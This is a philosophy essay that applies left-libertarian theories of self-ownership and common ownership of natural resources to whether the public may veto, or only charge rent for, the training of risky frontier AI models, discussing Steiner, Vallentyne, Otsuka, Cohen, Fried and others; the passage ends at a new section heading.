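# Common Ownership of Natural Resources and the Public's Claim over AI

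## Self-ownership, natural resources and the claim over AI

Left-libertarianism is a theory of justice which holds that each person fully owns herself and that natural resources such as land, minerals and air belong to everyone on some egalitarian basis. Philosophers have mostly used the claim about resources to argue over land taxes and basic income, but it also seems to bear on the newer dispute over the public's claim to AI. Suppose a company builds a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and there is a serious chance that the model will endanger everyone. The company trained the model on a large part of what humanity has written, in data centres that use land, electricity and chips made from mined metals. It bought the land, electricity and chips from willing sellers. Can the public still object, as an owner can object to how someone uses her property?

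Three philosophers did much to shape modern left-libertarianism. Hillel Steiner defended equal shares of resource value in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), and Peter Vallentyne argued that the division of resources should also make up for bad luck in talents and upbringing. Right-libertarians, of whom Robert Nozick is the best known, agree with all three about self-ownership, but hold that someone can come to own natural resources outright without asking others or paying them anything significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* distinguishes these left-libertarians from a school of market anarchists who use the same name and mainly object to the state.

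No left-libertarian appears to have applied the theory to frontier AI. The closest published work is probably a chapter by the political theorist Markus Furendal. In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), he asks whether training data are a kind of commons and cites left-libertarian work in passing.

### What an owner has

Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, argues that a self-owner has all the moral rights over her own person that a car's owner would have over the car under the strongest possible form of private property. These rights don't depend on the law. American law before the Civil War treated enslaved people as property, but on this view they still owned themselves, which is why slavery was so great an injustice.

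Vallentyne breaks full ownership into five rights:

- control: the owner may use the thing, and nobody else may use it without her consent;
- compensation: anyone who uses it without her consent owes her for doing so;
- enforcement: she may act to protect these rights, for instance by restraining someone who is about to violate them;
- transfer: she may sell, rent, lend or give the rights to others;
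- immunity to loss: nobody may strip her of the rights without her consent.

A person can hold some of these rights without the others, such as complete control over a thing without the right to sell it, or a right to compensation without any control. Saying that the public owns natural resources could therefore mean that the public holds all five rights, or only that someone owes it money. The public would need control rights to stop a training run, and enforcement rights too if the company went ahead anyway.

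Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, concede to their critic Barbara Fried that even the phrase "full ownership" leaves some of this open. The stronger my right to compensation from people who damage my property, the weaker their immunity to losing some of theirs, and the idea of ownership doesn't determine the balance. They still think the rights to control and transfer property are well defined. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, later added a sixth right, an immunity to owing rent or a user fee merely for holding the thing. If that is part of full ownership, a company that holds the deed to land but owes the public rent on it does not fully own the land.

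Self-ownership gives people some protection against dangerous machines even without a claim to resources, but how much is unclear when the danger is improbable. On the strict reading, someone fighting a dangerous fire wrongs me if she accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards and it flicks my hand. Vallentyne and colleagues expect most people with libertarian sympathies to reject that result. They therefore allow a looser reading, which leaves open whether an act wrongs someone if the probability of harm is very small, the harm is trivial, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or the act brings enormous benefits to others. A developer who puts the chance of disaster very low, or who promises cures for most diseases, could appeal to this looser reading. A claim based on resources would help here because an owner's right to refuse does not normally depend on the probability of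 harm.

### What counts as a natural resource

Left-libertarians define a natural resource as something without moral standing that no human agent has transformed, such as unimproved land, air or ore in the ground. Chairs, buildings and cleared farmland are artifacts, though Vallentyne adds that they are "composed partly of natural resources". The same is true of a chip, which contains some silicon and copper but takes a great deal of work to make. Economists use the term resource rent for the value of the natural part, excluding the labour and capital applied to it.

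The usual argument for common ownership of natural resources is that no human being made them, so there is no reason for the first claimant to collect the whole benefit. Vallentyne and colleagues treat this as an independent principle and say it would be a mistake to derive it from self-ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a more ambitious argument to Steiner, one of the paper's co-authors. On this argument, self-owners have to be somewhere, and if one person owned all the land, everyone else could exist only with that person's permission, so equal self-owners must own the external world equally. This is in slight tension with the joint paper, where Steiner and his co-authors grant only that self-ownership stops people from appropriating the space that others occupy.

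### Consent or payment

The distinction that matters most for AI is the legal one between property rules and liability rules, which Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Both are ways of protecting a right once the law has decided who holds it. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing without the owner's consent, which gives the owner what they call "a veto". Under a liability rule, others may take it without consent but must compensate the owner. One of their examples is a house. A neighbour who wants to buy it must agree a price with the owner, who can refuse any offer. If the government wants it for a road, however, it can use eminent domain, the legal power to force a sale, and pay her a sum set by a public body, even if she would have held out for more.

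If a property rule protects the public's resources, the public can block a dangerous model, whereas a liability rule would only entitle it to compensation.

Libertarians of both kinds trace the question of ownership to John Locke's *Second Treatise* of 1689. Locke supposed that God gave the earth to mankind in common, and asked how anyone could come to own part of it. He answered that a person who works on something in its natural state makes it his own by that labour, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Nozick later named this condition the Lockean proviso. It limits appropriation, which means acquiring property rights over something previously unowned or open to all. Locke's example is a man who takes a good draught of water from a river and injures nobody, since a whole river of the same water remains.

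Locke did not think appropriation needed permission. A man who gathers acorns under an oak owns them without consulting the rest of mankind, and he would starve if he had to. Yet Locke held that nobody may enclose part of an English common without the other commoners' consent, because the law of the land has left it common and because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. Grid capacity in a crowded country looks more like the English common than like Locke's river, where one man's drinking leaves plenty for others. Locke relied mainly on the legal reason, though, and he never claimed that scarcity by itself gives everyone a veto.

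### Four meanings of "common ownership"

Writers use the phrase "common ownership" loosely. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes "common ownership of the world" as the basis for every left-libertarian view, including those that require only payment. *Left libertarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on Libertarianism.org, says that individuals may use resources "only with the permission of society" and must also pay. Vallentyne, a leading left-libertarian, calls a general permission requirement "crazy", because every action uses some land or air and people could therefore do nothing without permission. In his earlier summary, *Left-libertarianism* (Vallentyne 2000), people may appropriate resources either with the permission of the members of society or by making a significant payment to them. The difference matters greatly for a dangerous AI system, because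 the public could block it if permission were required but not if payment were enough.

"Egalitarian ownership" is a safer general term. It has at least four versions:

- Common use: everyone may use a resource and no one may appropriate it.
- Joint ownership: use, or at least appropriation, needs the collective consent of all owners, by majority or unanimity.
- The equal-share view: anyone may appropriate without asking but must pay for value taken beyond an equal per-person share.
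- The equal-opportunity view: anyone may appropriate without asking but must leave others an equally good opportunity for wellbeing, or pay for the excess.

Of the four, only joint ownership plainly gives the public a veto. Under common use, the company could not fence off its site, but nobody could order it to leave so long as it violated no one's self-ownership.

### The argument in five premises

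The case for a public veto over risky AI needs all of the following:

1. Natural resources belong to everyone.
2. Frontier AI uses natural resources, or uses shared data that is relevantly like them.
3. The public's claim survives when companies buy those resources and manufacture things from them.
4. Ownership brings control, and not only payment.
5. That control reaches the dangers of the finished system.

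If all five premises hold, the public may, as an owner, forbid a dangerous model or set terms for it. This argument is a reconstruction from left-libertarian ideas, and Steiner, Vallentyne and Otsuka have not made it themselves. Someone could reject any one of the premises while accepting the other four.

Right-libertarians deny that natural resources belong to everyone. The most radical, such as Murray Rothbard, hold that resources begin unowned and that whoever claims them first owes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Kantians who hold that only a public authority can create conclusive property rights, which leaves humanity with no prior title to assert. These Kantians may well think the state can restrict AI, but they don't need common ownership to justify it.

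AI clearly uses some natural resources. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, lists semiconductors, data centres, cooling systems and electricity among its requirements and likens its physical footprint to heavy industry. Most of these are manufactured goods, so a critic can reply that the natural part is small. The claim about data is more open to objection, because people made the writings and natural resources are by definition not made by people. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, treats the scientific literature as an "information commons" and argues that AI makes it possible, for the first time, to turn that commons into private wealth. Another possible basis for the claim is Vallentyne's observation that almost all libertarians would return abandoned artifacts to the commons alongside natural resources. That might cover old texts that nobody claims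 any longer, but hardly last week's newspaper.

A company's lawyer would probably start by arguing that the mine owner sold the ore, a factory turned it into chips, and the buyer paid for them in full. Left-libertarians can answer that a seller cannot pass on more rights than he had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes private holdings, on Steiner's view, as "encumbered with a tax liability" towards those who have appropriated less. According to the older version of the entry, this constraint continues after appropriation. Vallentyne imagines two people who divide the world fairly between them. Ten years later two more people come into existence, through no choice of the first pair, and he thinks the old division is no longer fair. These arguments show how a claim to a fair share of value could outlast a sale, but a right to forbid would need a separate argument.

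Left-libertarians are the most likely to reject the step from ownership to control. Vallentyne holds that natural resources are initially protected only by a liability rule, not a property rule, so a company that takes more than its share owes money but doesn't need anyone's permission. Furendal reaches a similar conclusion by considering data. He finds the commons argument fairly attractive, but thinks it "only demonstrates why fair compensation is necessary", and that a capital grant or a basic income might be enough. He bases his case for going beyond compensation on democracy and on the power that AI companies may accumulate.

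Even if the public has a real veto over land, copper and power, that veto may not extend to what a model might do once it exists. An example from Vallentyne and colleagues can support either side. If I own a hammer, I am free to use the hammer as such, but I may not smash your car with it, because the act also uses your car. On one reading, this weakens the public's case. Smashing the car wrongs the car's owner, and releasing a dangerous model would likewise wrong the people it endangers, while the owners of the copper would have no special complaint. But Vallentyne and colleagues also say that an act is permissible only if it permissibly uses every object involved. An owner who withholds her copper can therefore block the whole project, even for reasons unrelated to copper. If she let the ore go years ago without conditions, however, she has nothing left to withhold by the time a developer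 trains the model.

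## The view that users owe payment and need no permission

The best-known left-libertarians, Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne, think that anyone may take land or ore without asking, provided that other people get a fair share or its equivalent. On their view, the public could not withhold the copper. This position suits someone who cares a great deal about individual freedom but doesn't believe that getting somewhere first entitles anyone to a fortune. It is much older than the name "left-libertarianism".

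### From ground rent to equal opportunity

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, gave an early version of this view in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race, and that a farmer who improves a field owns the improvement but not the earth itself. Every owner of cultivated land therefore owed the community a "ground-rent". Paine would have let owners keep their land and farm it without asking permission, but he wanted a ten per cent tax on inheritances. The tax would pay fifteen pounds to everyone who reached twenty-one and ten pounds a year to everyone from the age of fifty. Both rich and poor would receive the money, because it made up for a natural inheritance that they had all lost.

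Henry George, an American journalist and economist, went further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He proposed to tax away the rent of land, excluding anything the owner had built or planted on it, and to abolish all other taxes. Landowners would keep their titles and could build and sell as they pleased. "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent," he wrote. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism: A Review Essay*, calls this "single tax" probably the most famous example of left-wing Lockean thinking in action. Under George's plan, the public would collect nearly the whole value of the land but would have no say, as its owner, in how it was used.

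George's tax was for the benefit of fellow citizens. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, extends the claim to the whole world and bases it on a theory of rights. He argues that "nothing gets made from nothing". Every manufactured thing is ultimately made from natural resources, so a person's title to it can be no better than the titles to those resources, much as Elizabeth's title to the English throne depends on William the Conqueror's. Steiner then argues that once people have appropriated everything, each person has a right to an equal portion of the value of nature. He would require owners to pay the value of their natural resources into a global fund, from which everyone would draw an equal amount, either as a basic income or as a lump sum to start life with.

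Steiner insists that this money is redress, not a welfare benefit. Owners owe it because they hold more than their share and so exclude others from resources those people would otherwise be free to use. The people owed have no veto, even though Steiner thinks that the holder of a right may waive it or enforce it as she chooses. Mazor and Vallentyne (2018) report in *Libertarianism, Left and Right* that he permits people to take more than their share if they pay the market value of the excess to those who have taken less. Even if someone could refuse the money and insist on the land, she would get only her own portion, with no say over what others did with theirs.

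Otsuka and Vallentyne think that equal shares of natural resources are not egalitarian enough. Mazor and Vallentyne illustrate the complaint with two people and a single resource, manna. One of them has an illness, through no fault of his own, and needs two thirds of the manna to survive. The other needs only one third. If the healthy person takes an equal share, half, the sick person dies. Otsuka concludes that people with worse luck have a stronger claim to natural resources from the start. According to a review of *Libertarianism without Inequality*, he allows a person to acquire unowned resources on the condition that she leaves nobody else at a disadvantage in "opportunity for welfare". Vallentyne defends a similar condition in terms of opportunity for wellbeing.

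### Vallentyne's argument against asking permission

Vallentyne gives the fullest argument for letting people use natural resources without consent. He first objects that a general requirement to get permission would leave people unable to do anything. Self-ownership would not help, since it covers only a person's own body, and Mazor and Vallentyne remark that it doesn't even guarantee a right to breathe.

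Vallentyne infers that a plausible theory must be "unilateralist", meaning that it must let people use and appropriate natural resources without anyone's consent in many circumstances. His point about freedom supports the claim about use. For appropriation, he relies more on people's need for secure possession of some things. Together, the two points rule out a property rule as the starting point.

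He replaces consent with a liability rule, under which people need no permission to take resources but owe compensation if they take more than a fair share. Since nobody made the land or the ore, he does not conclude that the first person to arrive may keep everything.

This fair-share condition always applies, so a fair division can become unfair when oil is discovered or new people arrive. Vallentyne also applies it to people who use resources without claiming to own them. Mazor and Vallentyne give the example of someone who picks one of the last three apples in a society and offers the other members nothing. Similarly, a data centre that took too much cooling water from a river would owe something for it even if nobody owned the river.

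This is a strong argument against requiring consent for every use of nature, but a weaker one against requiring it only for large holdings. People would still have plenty of freedom if they could walk, breathe, farm and build houses without asking, and needed permission only to take more than an equal share. Vallentyne says that there is no need for consent "as long as one appropriates no more than one's fair share", which leaves open whether larger holdings need it. For those, he follows Nozick in reading Locke's proviso to allow excess in return for compensation, and he adopts that reading at the outset without much argument. A developer with many data centres may well be a large holder, so the argument is weakest in the case that matters for AI.

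Reiff (2023) argues in *Left Libertarianism for the Twenty-First Century* that even if natural resources began as joint property, people could come to own them without the consent of every joint owner. Nozick allowed the state to prohibit risky behaviour if it compensated the people it restrained, since some of them might never have violated anyone's rights. Reiff reasons that if compensation can justify that sort of compulsion, it can also justify making joint owners give up their interest in a resource. This argument won't persuade anyone who rejects Nozick's principle. The principle could also be used against AI developers, since it would let a state forbid a risky training run if it compensated the company for the possibility that the run would have been harmless.

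Still, libertarians widely agree on the basic structure. *On Mack on Locke on Property* points out that standard right-libertarian theories and the left-libertarian alternative both treat appropriation as just when the appropriator pays suitable compensation, and differ only over the amount.

### Working out the payment

On the equal-share view the amount follows from a simple formula:

payment owed = competitive value of the resources a person holds − (total value of all resources ÷ number of people)

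The competitive value of resources is what they would fetch in an auction or a well-functioning market, without any improvements. If the amount a person owes is negative, the person is due money.

If ten people live on an island with natural resources worth 1,000, an equal share is 100. If Ruth holds resources worth 300, she owes 200. Her payment raises the other nine people's total from 700 to 900, an average of 100 each. If seven of them already hold exactly 100 each and the other two, both boatbuilders, hold nothing, then on Steiner's view each boatbuilder should get 100 of Ruth's payment and the seven should get none of it. Under the global fund, Ruth pays in 300 and draws out 100, which gives the same result.

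In Vallentyne and colleagues' slightly different wording of the rule, a claimant pays each other person a per-person share of everything she claims, including the part within her own fair share. Ruth would pay 30 to each of her nine neighbours, or 270 in total, and receive 70 as her share of the 700 they hold, so her net payment is again 200. The two wordings give different results only when some resources remain unclaimed.

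Ruth's own work does not change what she owes. If she builds a mill worth 5,000 on her land, she still owes 200. But if a prospector finds ore under it and the value of the land in its natural state rises from 300 to 600, the island's resources are now worth 1,300, an equal share is 130, and she owes 470. Nine tenths of the increase goes to her neighbours. If no ore were found but two more people joined the original ten, an equal share would fall to about 83 and she would owe about 217.

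Under the equal-opportunity view, Ruth's 200 can go to somebody else. Suppose Sam, one of the seven with a full 100 of land, has had a painful illness since birth. The boatbuilders own no land but are healthy and talented, and everyone wants to hire them, so their prospects are as good as Ruth's. On Vallentyne's version, the whole 200 might go to Sam. The size of the payment can also change, because a person's fair share now depends on her other advantages. If Ruth were the one with the illness, she might be entitled to all 300 and owe nothing.

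Vallentyne limits what Ruth owes to the competitive value of her excess, so she owes Sam no more than 200 even if that does little to improve his life. Fried reports that Vallentyne and the philosopher Allan Gibbard once suggested that society could charge far more, up to whatever it could have extracted as the collective owner of all resources. A monopolist of land and air could demand almost everything people earn, since hardly anyone can earn a living without them. If Ruth's mill brought in 2,000 and she had no other way to earn it, the charge could approach 2,000. Fried objects that this makes talented people pay more than others for the same land, which is hard to reconcile with equal shares. Vallentyne's later work uses the competitive price, though he and his colleagues acknowledge that left-libertarians still disagree about whether to count the value of opportunities to improve a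 resource.

### What follows for an AI developer

Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne don't discuss AI in these works, but under a liability rule, a developer that pays in full for its excess land, minerals and water doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model. Vallentyne would therefore reject the fourth premise of the argument for a public veto, at least in its simple form.

The payment also does not depend on how dangerous the use is, unless the danger itself counts as using more than a fair share. Suppose two identical data centres on neighbouring plots use the same amount of water and power, one to forecast the weather and the other to train a model that its own engineers fear. Both owe the same amount. A tax of this kind might slow AI development a little by making land and energy more expensive, but it would slow weather forecasting just as much.

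Vallentyne favours distributing the money globally, because he sees no reason to think that the value of a country's resources belongs only to its residents. He adds that people who will certainly exist in the future have the same rights as people alive now. On this view, if a county taxed a data centre and spent the proceeds on its own schools, the developer would still owe the rest of the world.

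Vallentyne states the rule for individuals, which makes it harder to calculate what is owed when a company owns the resource. If three islanders owned Ruth's land through a company and held no other resources, each would have exactly 100, and they would owe nothing. By the same reasoning, a company with millions of small shareholders could control an enormous site while nobody held more than a fair share. A left-libertarian could sensibly reply that control over the site is itself a valuable resource and that the executives have most of it, but this reply needs a different formula.

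The argument so far assumes that the developer pays, but no developer does at present because there is no global fund to pay into. Existing property taxes and mining royalties may cover part of the debt, but states collect them for their own purposes. Vallentyne treats paying the fair share as a continuing requirement for ownership, so a developer in arrears might not rightfully own everything it holds. He doesn't settle how people may enforce their rights, but he is inclined to allow force only to minimise uncompensated harm from violations of rights. That seems to support collecting the debt more than shutting the developer down. Many other large landowners are also in arrears, and the public would have as good a case against them.

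Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, reads Otsuka as allowing a person to appropriate more than she needs for bare survival only if the result is equal opportunity for welfare for everyone. Vallentyne notes that Otsuka doesn't require a competitive rent. A developer whose holdings left others with worse prospects could not fix this just by paying the market value of the excess, and might have no valid title to those holdings at all, a much harsher result for the company. But Otsuka's condition concerns how well off people are, so a developer that met it would not need their permission.

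### Objections from Fried, Risse and Arneson

Fried doubts that left-libertarianism has enough settled content to yield conclusions like these. She points out that each of the powers that make up ownership gives one person more freedom by leaving others with less. In her view, the idea of self-ownership doesn't settle whether owning your body gives you the right to stop me from blowing smoke in your face from two feet away, or from imitating your voice in a commercial.

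Mazor and Vallentyne defend the reply that control rights, at least, are well defined. They imagine a man who is late for an appointment and starts to jog past some pedestrians, creating a small risk that his hand will hit one of them. Fried seems to think that libertarians must balance his control over his body against the pedestrians' control over theirs. Mazor and Vallentyne answer that owning a body never included the right to move it wherever one likes. Full self-ownership gives the pedestrians a right against even small risks, so it clearly forbids the jogging. They more or less admit that this result is ridiculous. They would instead allow trivial risks, much as the looser reading of self-ownership does, but they leave open what makes a risk trivial. Fried could fairly say that this leaves control rights indeterminate.

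She makes a similar complaint about the resources themselves. On the narrowest view she considers, the state taxes land and compensates existing landowners, and not much changes. At the other extreme, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs suggests that people might have to share all the external means that affect their capacity to pursue a good life, whether natural or made. Left-libertarians and their allies have included language, art and science, and Van Parijs adds a culturally transmitted work ethic. An AI developer might therefore owe rent on a small amount of land or on much of human culture. Vallentyne and his colleagues respond that left-libertarianism is a family of theories, and no more varied than liberalism or egalitarianism. That is a good defence of the label, but it doesn't settle which resources the developer would owe rent on.

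Fried's best-known criticism is that left-libertarianism is "liberal egalitarianism in drag". Liberal egalitarians, such as John Rawls, want to limit inequalities that come from luck, and most of them don't start from self-ownership. Fried observes that many left-libertarian schemes raise money according to one principle and spend it according to another. On the island, Ruth pays because she has too much land, while Sam receives money because he is ill. Fried asks why the state may give more to untalented people because they lack talent if it may not take more from talented people because they have it.

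Steiner answers that the genetic information parents pass on to a child is a natural resource, since it comes down from creatures who were neither persons nor made things. Parents of children with valuable genes should therefore pay into the global fund, and the parents of less fortunate children would gain overall. This removes the mismatch between taxing and spending, but it requires a tax that most people would find bizarre. Otsuka and Vallentyne can't use this answer as it stands, because they appeal directly to fairness. In their joint reply with Steiner, they accept the description and call such left-libertarians "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians". They add that their approach differs from Rawls's because they ask who may acquire natural resources before asking how to divide the fruits of cooperation, and because they apply their answer to the whole world and not just to one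 society. In *Left-libertarianism, once more*, Fried (2005) stood by both of her main claims.

If Fried is right, people who only want AI companies to pay more tax can still rely on ordinary egalitarian arguments. Her criticism matters more to those who hoped ownership would justify control over AI in a way that ordinary arguments about fairness cannot.

Risse (2004), in *Does left-libertarianism have coherent foundations?*, raises a different objection to Otsuka. He grants that a person can consistently accept both self-ownership and equal ownership of the world. But he argues that the reasons for each principle count against the other, so anyone who took either set of reasons seriously would have to reject half of the theory. In Kirkpatrick's (2023) account of the worry in *United by Nature*, self-ownership seems to rest on individualistic ideals, and equal ownership of the world on solidarity.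 Risse thinks left-libertarians can avoid this problem only by taking on more commitments than most of them want or by accepting a philosophically shallow theory.

Vallentyne and his colleagues see little need for a single foundation. Persons direct their own lives and have moral standing, they argue, whereas ore has no moral standing and nobody made it, so it isn't surprising that different principles apply to them. This seems right, and it shows that the two principles are compatible, but it doesn't explain why someone moved by the reasons for self-ownership should also accept equality in resources. Steiner, writing alone, offers an explanation by deriving both principles from a right to equal freedom, but this helps Otsuka only if he accepts the same starting point. Kirkpatrick, a left-libertarian himself, finds the joint reply inadequate and tries to derive both principles largely from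 the same grounds, beginning with a natural right to sovereignty. He also notes that natural law thinkers since the Middle Ages have combined personal liberty with some form of common ownership, which is at least a reason not to dismiss the combination as confused.

Risse's objection matters to the argument about AI mainly because it suggests that a person might have to choose between self-ownership and equal ownership of the world. Someone who kept only self-ownership would have no resource claim against a developer, while someone who kept only equal ownership would keep the claim but lose the main reason left-libertarians give for being so wary of collective control.

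In a related objection to Otsuka, Arneson says self-ownership appeals to people because they want wide freedom to live as they choose, which a bare legal title to one's own body doesn't provide. Once self-ownership includes that freedom, Arneson argues, it conflicts with equal ownership of the world more than Otsuka admits. Under Otsuka's rule, the more able a person is, the less she may appropriate, unless she helps the less able to the required extent. Arneson thinks this comes too close to discriminating against people for the traits they were born with.

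As Arneson acknowledges in a note, Otsuka claims only that real freedom and egalitarian ownership are compatible in some circumstances. Mazor and Vallentyne add that Otsuka would not let the rules on resources restrict the freedom of people with greater advantages too much. They find this puzzling because elsewhere he accepts a weaker, formal kind of self-ownership. Arneson's criticism also makes the distinction between payment and permission look less sharp than it does in Vallentyne's argument. If a talented engineer may not acquire land until she has helped enough people, or if a developer owes nearly everything it earns, nobody has a veto, but these conditions could stop them as effectively as a veto would.

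Arneson also objects that even formal self-ownership is too extreme because it implies, for instance, that nobody may force a bystander to lift a drowning child out of a puddle. Mazor and Vallentyne reply that the bystander may still have a moral duty to help, though not one that others can enforce, and that a principle allowing forced assistance might also allow the state to take a sighted person's eye and give it to a blind person. In his own work, Vallentyne considers a harder case, slightly injuring one innocent person to save millions. He says this would be unjust, but that reasonable and decent people would typically do it anyway and would owe the victim compensation. By the same reasoning, a government that forcibly restrained a laboratory's innocent staff to prevent a catastrophe might act unjustly towards them and still do what a decent person would do.

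## The view that use needs the owners' collective consent

If the public jointly owned natural resources, it could veto their use, which a right to payment alone would not allow. The few defenders of joint ownership do not appear to have applied it to AI, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

This view starts from how people normally treat things they own together. If four sisters inherit a house, one of them may not turn the cellar into a fireworks factory just by offering the others a fair rent. Equal owners expect an equal say in what happens to the house as well as an equal share of its value. Since nobody made the earth, someone could reasonably ask why a large enough payment should buy one person the right to decide alone how to use it.

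Payment also works badly when the loss is very large. If I trample a farmer's field, he can buy grain with the money I pay him, but money can't compensate people for a disaster that kills them. If a liability rule lets a developer risk everyone's lives and pay compensation afterwards, then in the worst case the developer pays nothing, because nobody is left to compensate. Requiring the owners' consent avoids this problem because they can refuse before the developer takes the risk.

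### Consent to use and consent to own

Vallentyne distinguishes two versions of joint ownership. The radical version requires consent for any use of natural resources, while the moderate version requires it only for appropriation. On the moderate version, I could pick apples in a wood without asking, but I would need consent to fence off the trees. Vallentyne cites James Grunebaum's *Private Ownership* (1987) as an example of the moderate version.

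In practice, Grunebaum's system might closely resemble a system of rents. In *G.A. Cohen, Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1998), a review of a book by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, Vallentyne reports that Grunebaum thinks joint owners would usually be wise to rent out their resources and divide the proceeds equally. People might receive about as much as they would from Steiner's global fund. But joint owners could also refuse to rent to someone, or set conditions on how she uses the resources.

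Under the moderate version, the owner of a data centre needs the public's collective consent to acquire the site, but a developer who hires machines there to train a model does not, because the developer appropriates nothing. If the public agreed to private ownership of the site years ago, when it held a warehouse, the training run requires no further consent. The public could control the run itself only under the radical version or through a lease on the site with continuing conditions.

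The view's implications also depend on what happens if the owners fail to agree. In the model Cohen considers, nobody may then use anything. The same review describes Allan Gibbard's alternative, in which everyone may still use the resources in common. Vallentyne calls this "much more plausible", but still rejects it because people would need actual consent to own anything. Under Gibbard's rule, a developer that failed to win consent could still use the land, but few companies would install machinery worth billions of dollars on a site they could not keep others off. The public would therefore have something close to a veto in practice, even though the training run would not violate its rights.

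### Able and Infirm

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, tells the best-known story about joint ownership. Two people, Able and Infirm, each own themselves and jointly own everything else. Able can farm, while Infirm can produce nothing. Neither may use the land without the other's consent. Each cares only about himself, and both will die if nobody farms. Able can't wait for Infirm to starve and then take the land, because Cohen stipulates that Able would die at least as soon.

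Infirm's veto therefore gives him something to bargain with. Suppose Able can grow ten sacks of grain a year and each man needs three to live, which leaves four to bargain over. Able's skill doesn't get him a larger share of these four, since the harvest depends on Infirm's consent as much as on Able's work. If the two are equally stubborn, each will end up with five sacks, even though nobody has forced Able to help Infirm.

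The obvious objection is that joint ownership makes Able's self-ownership only formal, because he owns his arms but may not dig with them unless Infirm agrees. Cohen accepts this and provisionally concludes that joint ownership of the world, if it is real, fully determines the outcome and makes people's other rights "merely official".

Cohen used the story to challenge Nozick, not to recommend the arrangement. Nozick held that a worker with no property is a full self-owner even if he has to sell his labour to live. If formal self-ownership is enough for the worker, Able has nothing to complain about either. If Able is entitled to more than that, Nozick needs to explain why the worker isn't. The libertarians Richard Epstein and Tom Palmer, among others, criticised the story. Weinberg, in *Self‐ and world‐ownership* (1998), replied that they had misunderstood its role in Cohen's argument and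 were wrong to think the original ownership of the world is important for resolving disputes in political philosophy. The second point is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the story to support a public veto over AI, because that veto depends on original ownership.

If we put a developer in Able's place and the public in Infirm's, the public could demand safety tests, a share of the profits, or an end to the project. But the same veto would cover hospitals and farms, which also use land and water. Under a unanimity rule, one person anywhere in the world could block a maternity ward. Owners could also demand payment for their consent. If a clinic is worth 1,000 to its ten joint owners and each demands 150, the demands total 1,500 and the clinic isn't built. With eight billion owners, such demands would prevent people from building almost anything.

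A veto also protects people only if they value safety more than what the developer offers. If Able wanted to plant a crop with a small chance of poisoning the valley, Infirm might agree in return for an extra sack. Similarly, people who badly need money or a new medicine might consent to a dangerous model, and the poorest would probably accept the least in return.

### Vallentyne's objections

Vallentyne's objection about freedom of action seems to defeat a unanimity rule for all uses. In *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, Abizadeh (2013) agrees that someone who must ask every other human being before she can meet her basic needs "might as well die". But he points out that joint owners don't have to decide unanimously. They could use majority rule, or majority rule subject to each person's right to use some resources without asking.

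Under the second of these rules, Able could feed himself without Infirm's permission, and a vote would settle only the larger questions. But Infirm would lose most of his protection, because if there were two Ables in the valley, they could outvote him. Similarly, a majority of humanity could approve an AI model that a minority expected to kill them.

Another objection is that Grunebaum's version leaves people's possessions insecure. People may grow and gather apples without asking, but they don't own the apples until others consent. Until then, anyone may take apples from the pile as long as she doesn't touch the person who gathered them. Few people would plant an orchard under those conditions. A defender of joint ownership can reply that the owners could consent in general terms. A legislature could grant everyone secure possession of crops, homes and tools, and decide separately only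 on very large holdings. The result would look much like ordinary property law. Vallentyne would presumably still object that the majority could refuse to grant this security.

He also argues that getting consent is impractical, since communicating with the other owners is almost always impossible, very difficult or expensive. This is convincing for apple pickers but much less so for frontier AI, because only a few companies train frontier models and they plan their largest training runs well in advance. They would not lose much by applying to a representative body, as the builders of airports and dams already do.

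Vallentyne accepts that people who take more than a fair share acquire a duty to promote equality of opportunity, which restricts their initial liberty to use their own persons as they please. But he limits the duty to what the money they owe can efficiently achieve, so it gives nobody else a right to stop them.

### Consent only for very large or irreversible uses

A narrower rule would let people use resources freely in most cases and require collective consent only for very large or irreversible uses. French heirs who own a house in common already follow a similar rule. Those with two thirds of the shares can make routine management decisions, but a sale normally needs everyone's agreement. Under the narrower rule, most farms and hospitals could use resources without a vote, while a frontier AI developer might need collective consent.

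The quantity of resources a project uses is a poor guide to its danger. A company might fill a valley with machines that forecast the weather, while a biologist in a rented room makes a new pathogen with a few litres of water. A test based on quantity would cover the company but not the biologist. We could extend the test to the biologist, but our reason would be the pathogen rather than the water used to make it.

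Irreversibility fits better with ownership. If someone permanently ruins an aquifer, her co-owners lose something they can't get back, however much she pays them. Some AI disasters would cause the same kind of loss. For instance, machines that nobody could switch off might take over most of the world's land and water. But an AI-designed plague that killed people and left the forests healthier would not damage the common property, so its victims' complaint would rest on self-ownership instead.

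The history of American nuclear power also suggests that a technology's danger can be enough to justify government control, even if the government doesn't own the materials. A 1946 law gave the federal government ownership of all fissionable material. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, but companies still needed a licence to hold and use the fuel.

Ownership could still affect the burden of proof, because an owner can refuse without showing that harm is likely. A regulator who restricts an activity because it is dangerous usually needs some evidence of the danger, which is hard to get for a model that doesn't exist yet. This is probably the best reason for wanting an owner's veto on top of ordinary regulation. Under the narrow rule, though, the public can veto only certain kinds of use, and someone first has to justify including frontier training runs among them, most obviously on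 the grounds that they are dangerous.

### Citizens or everyone alive

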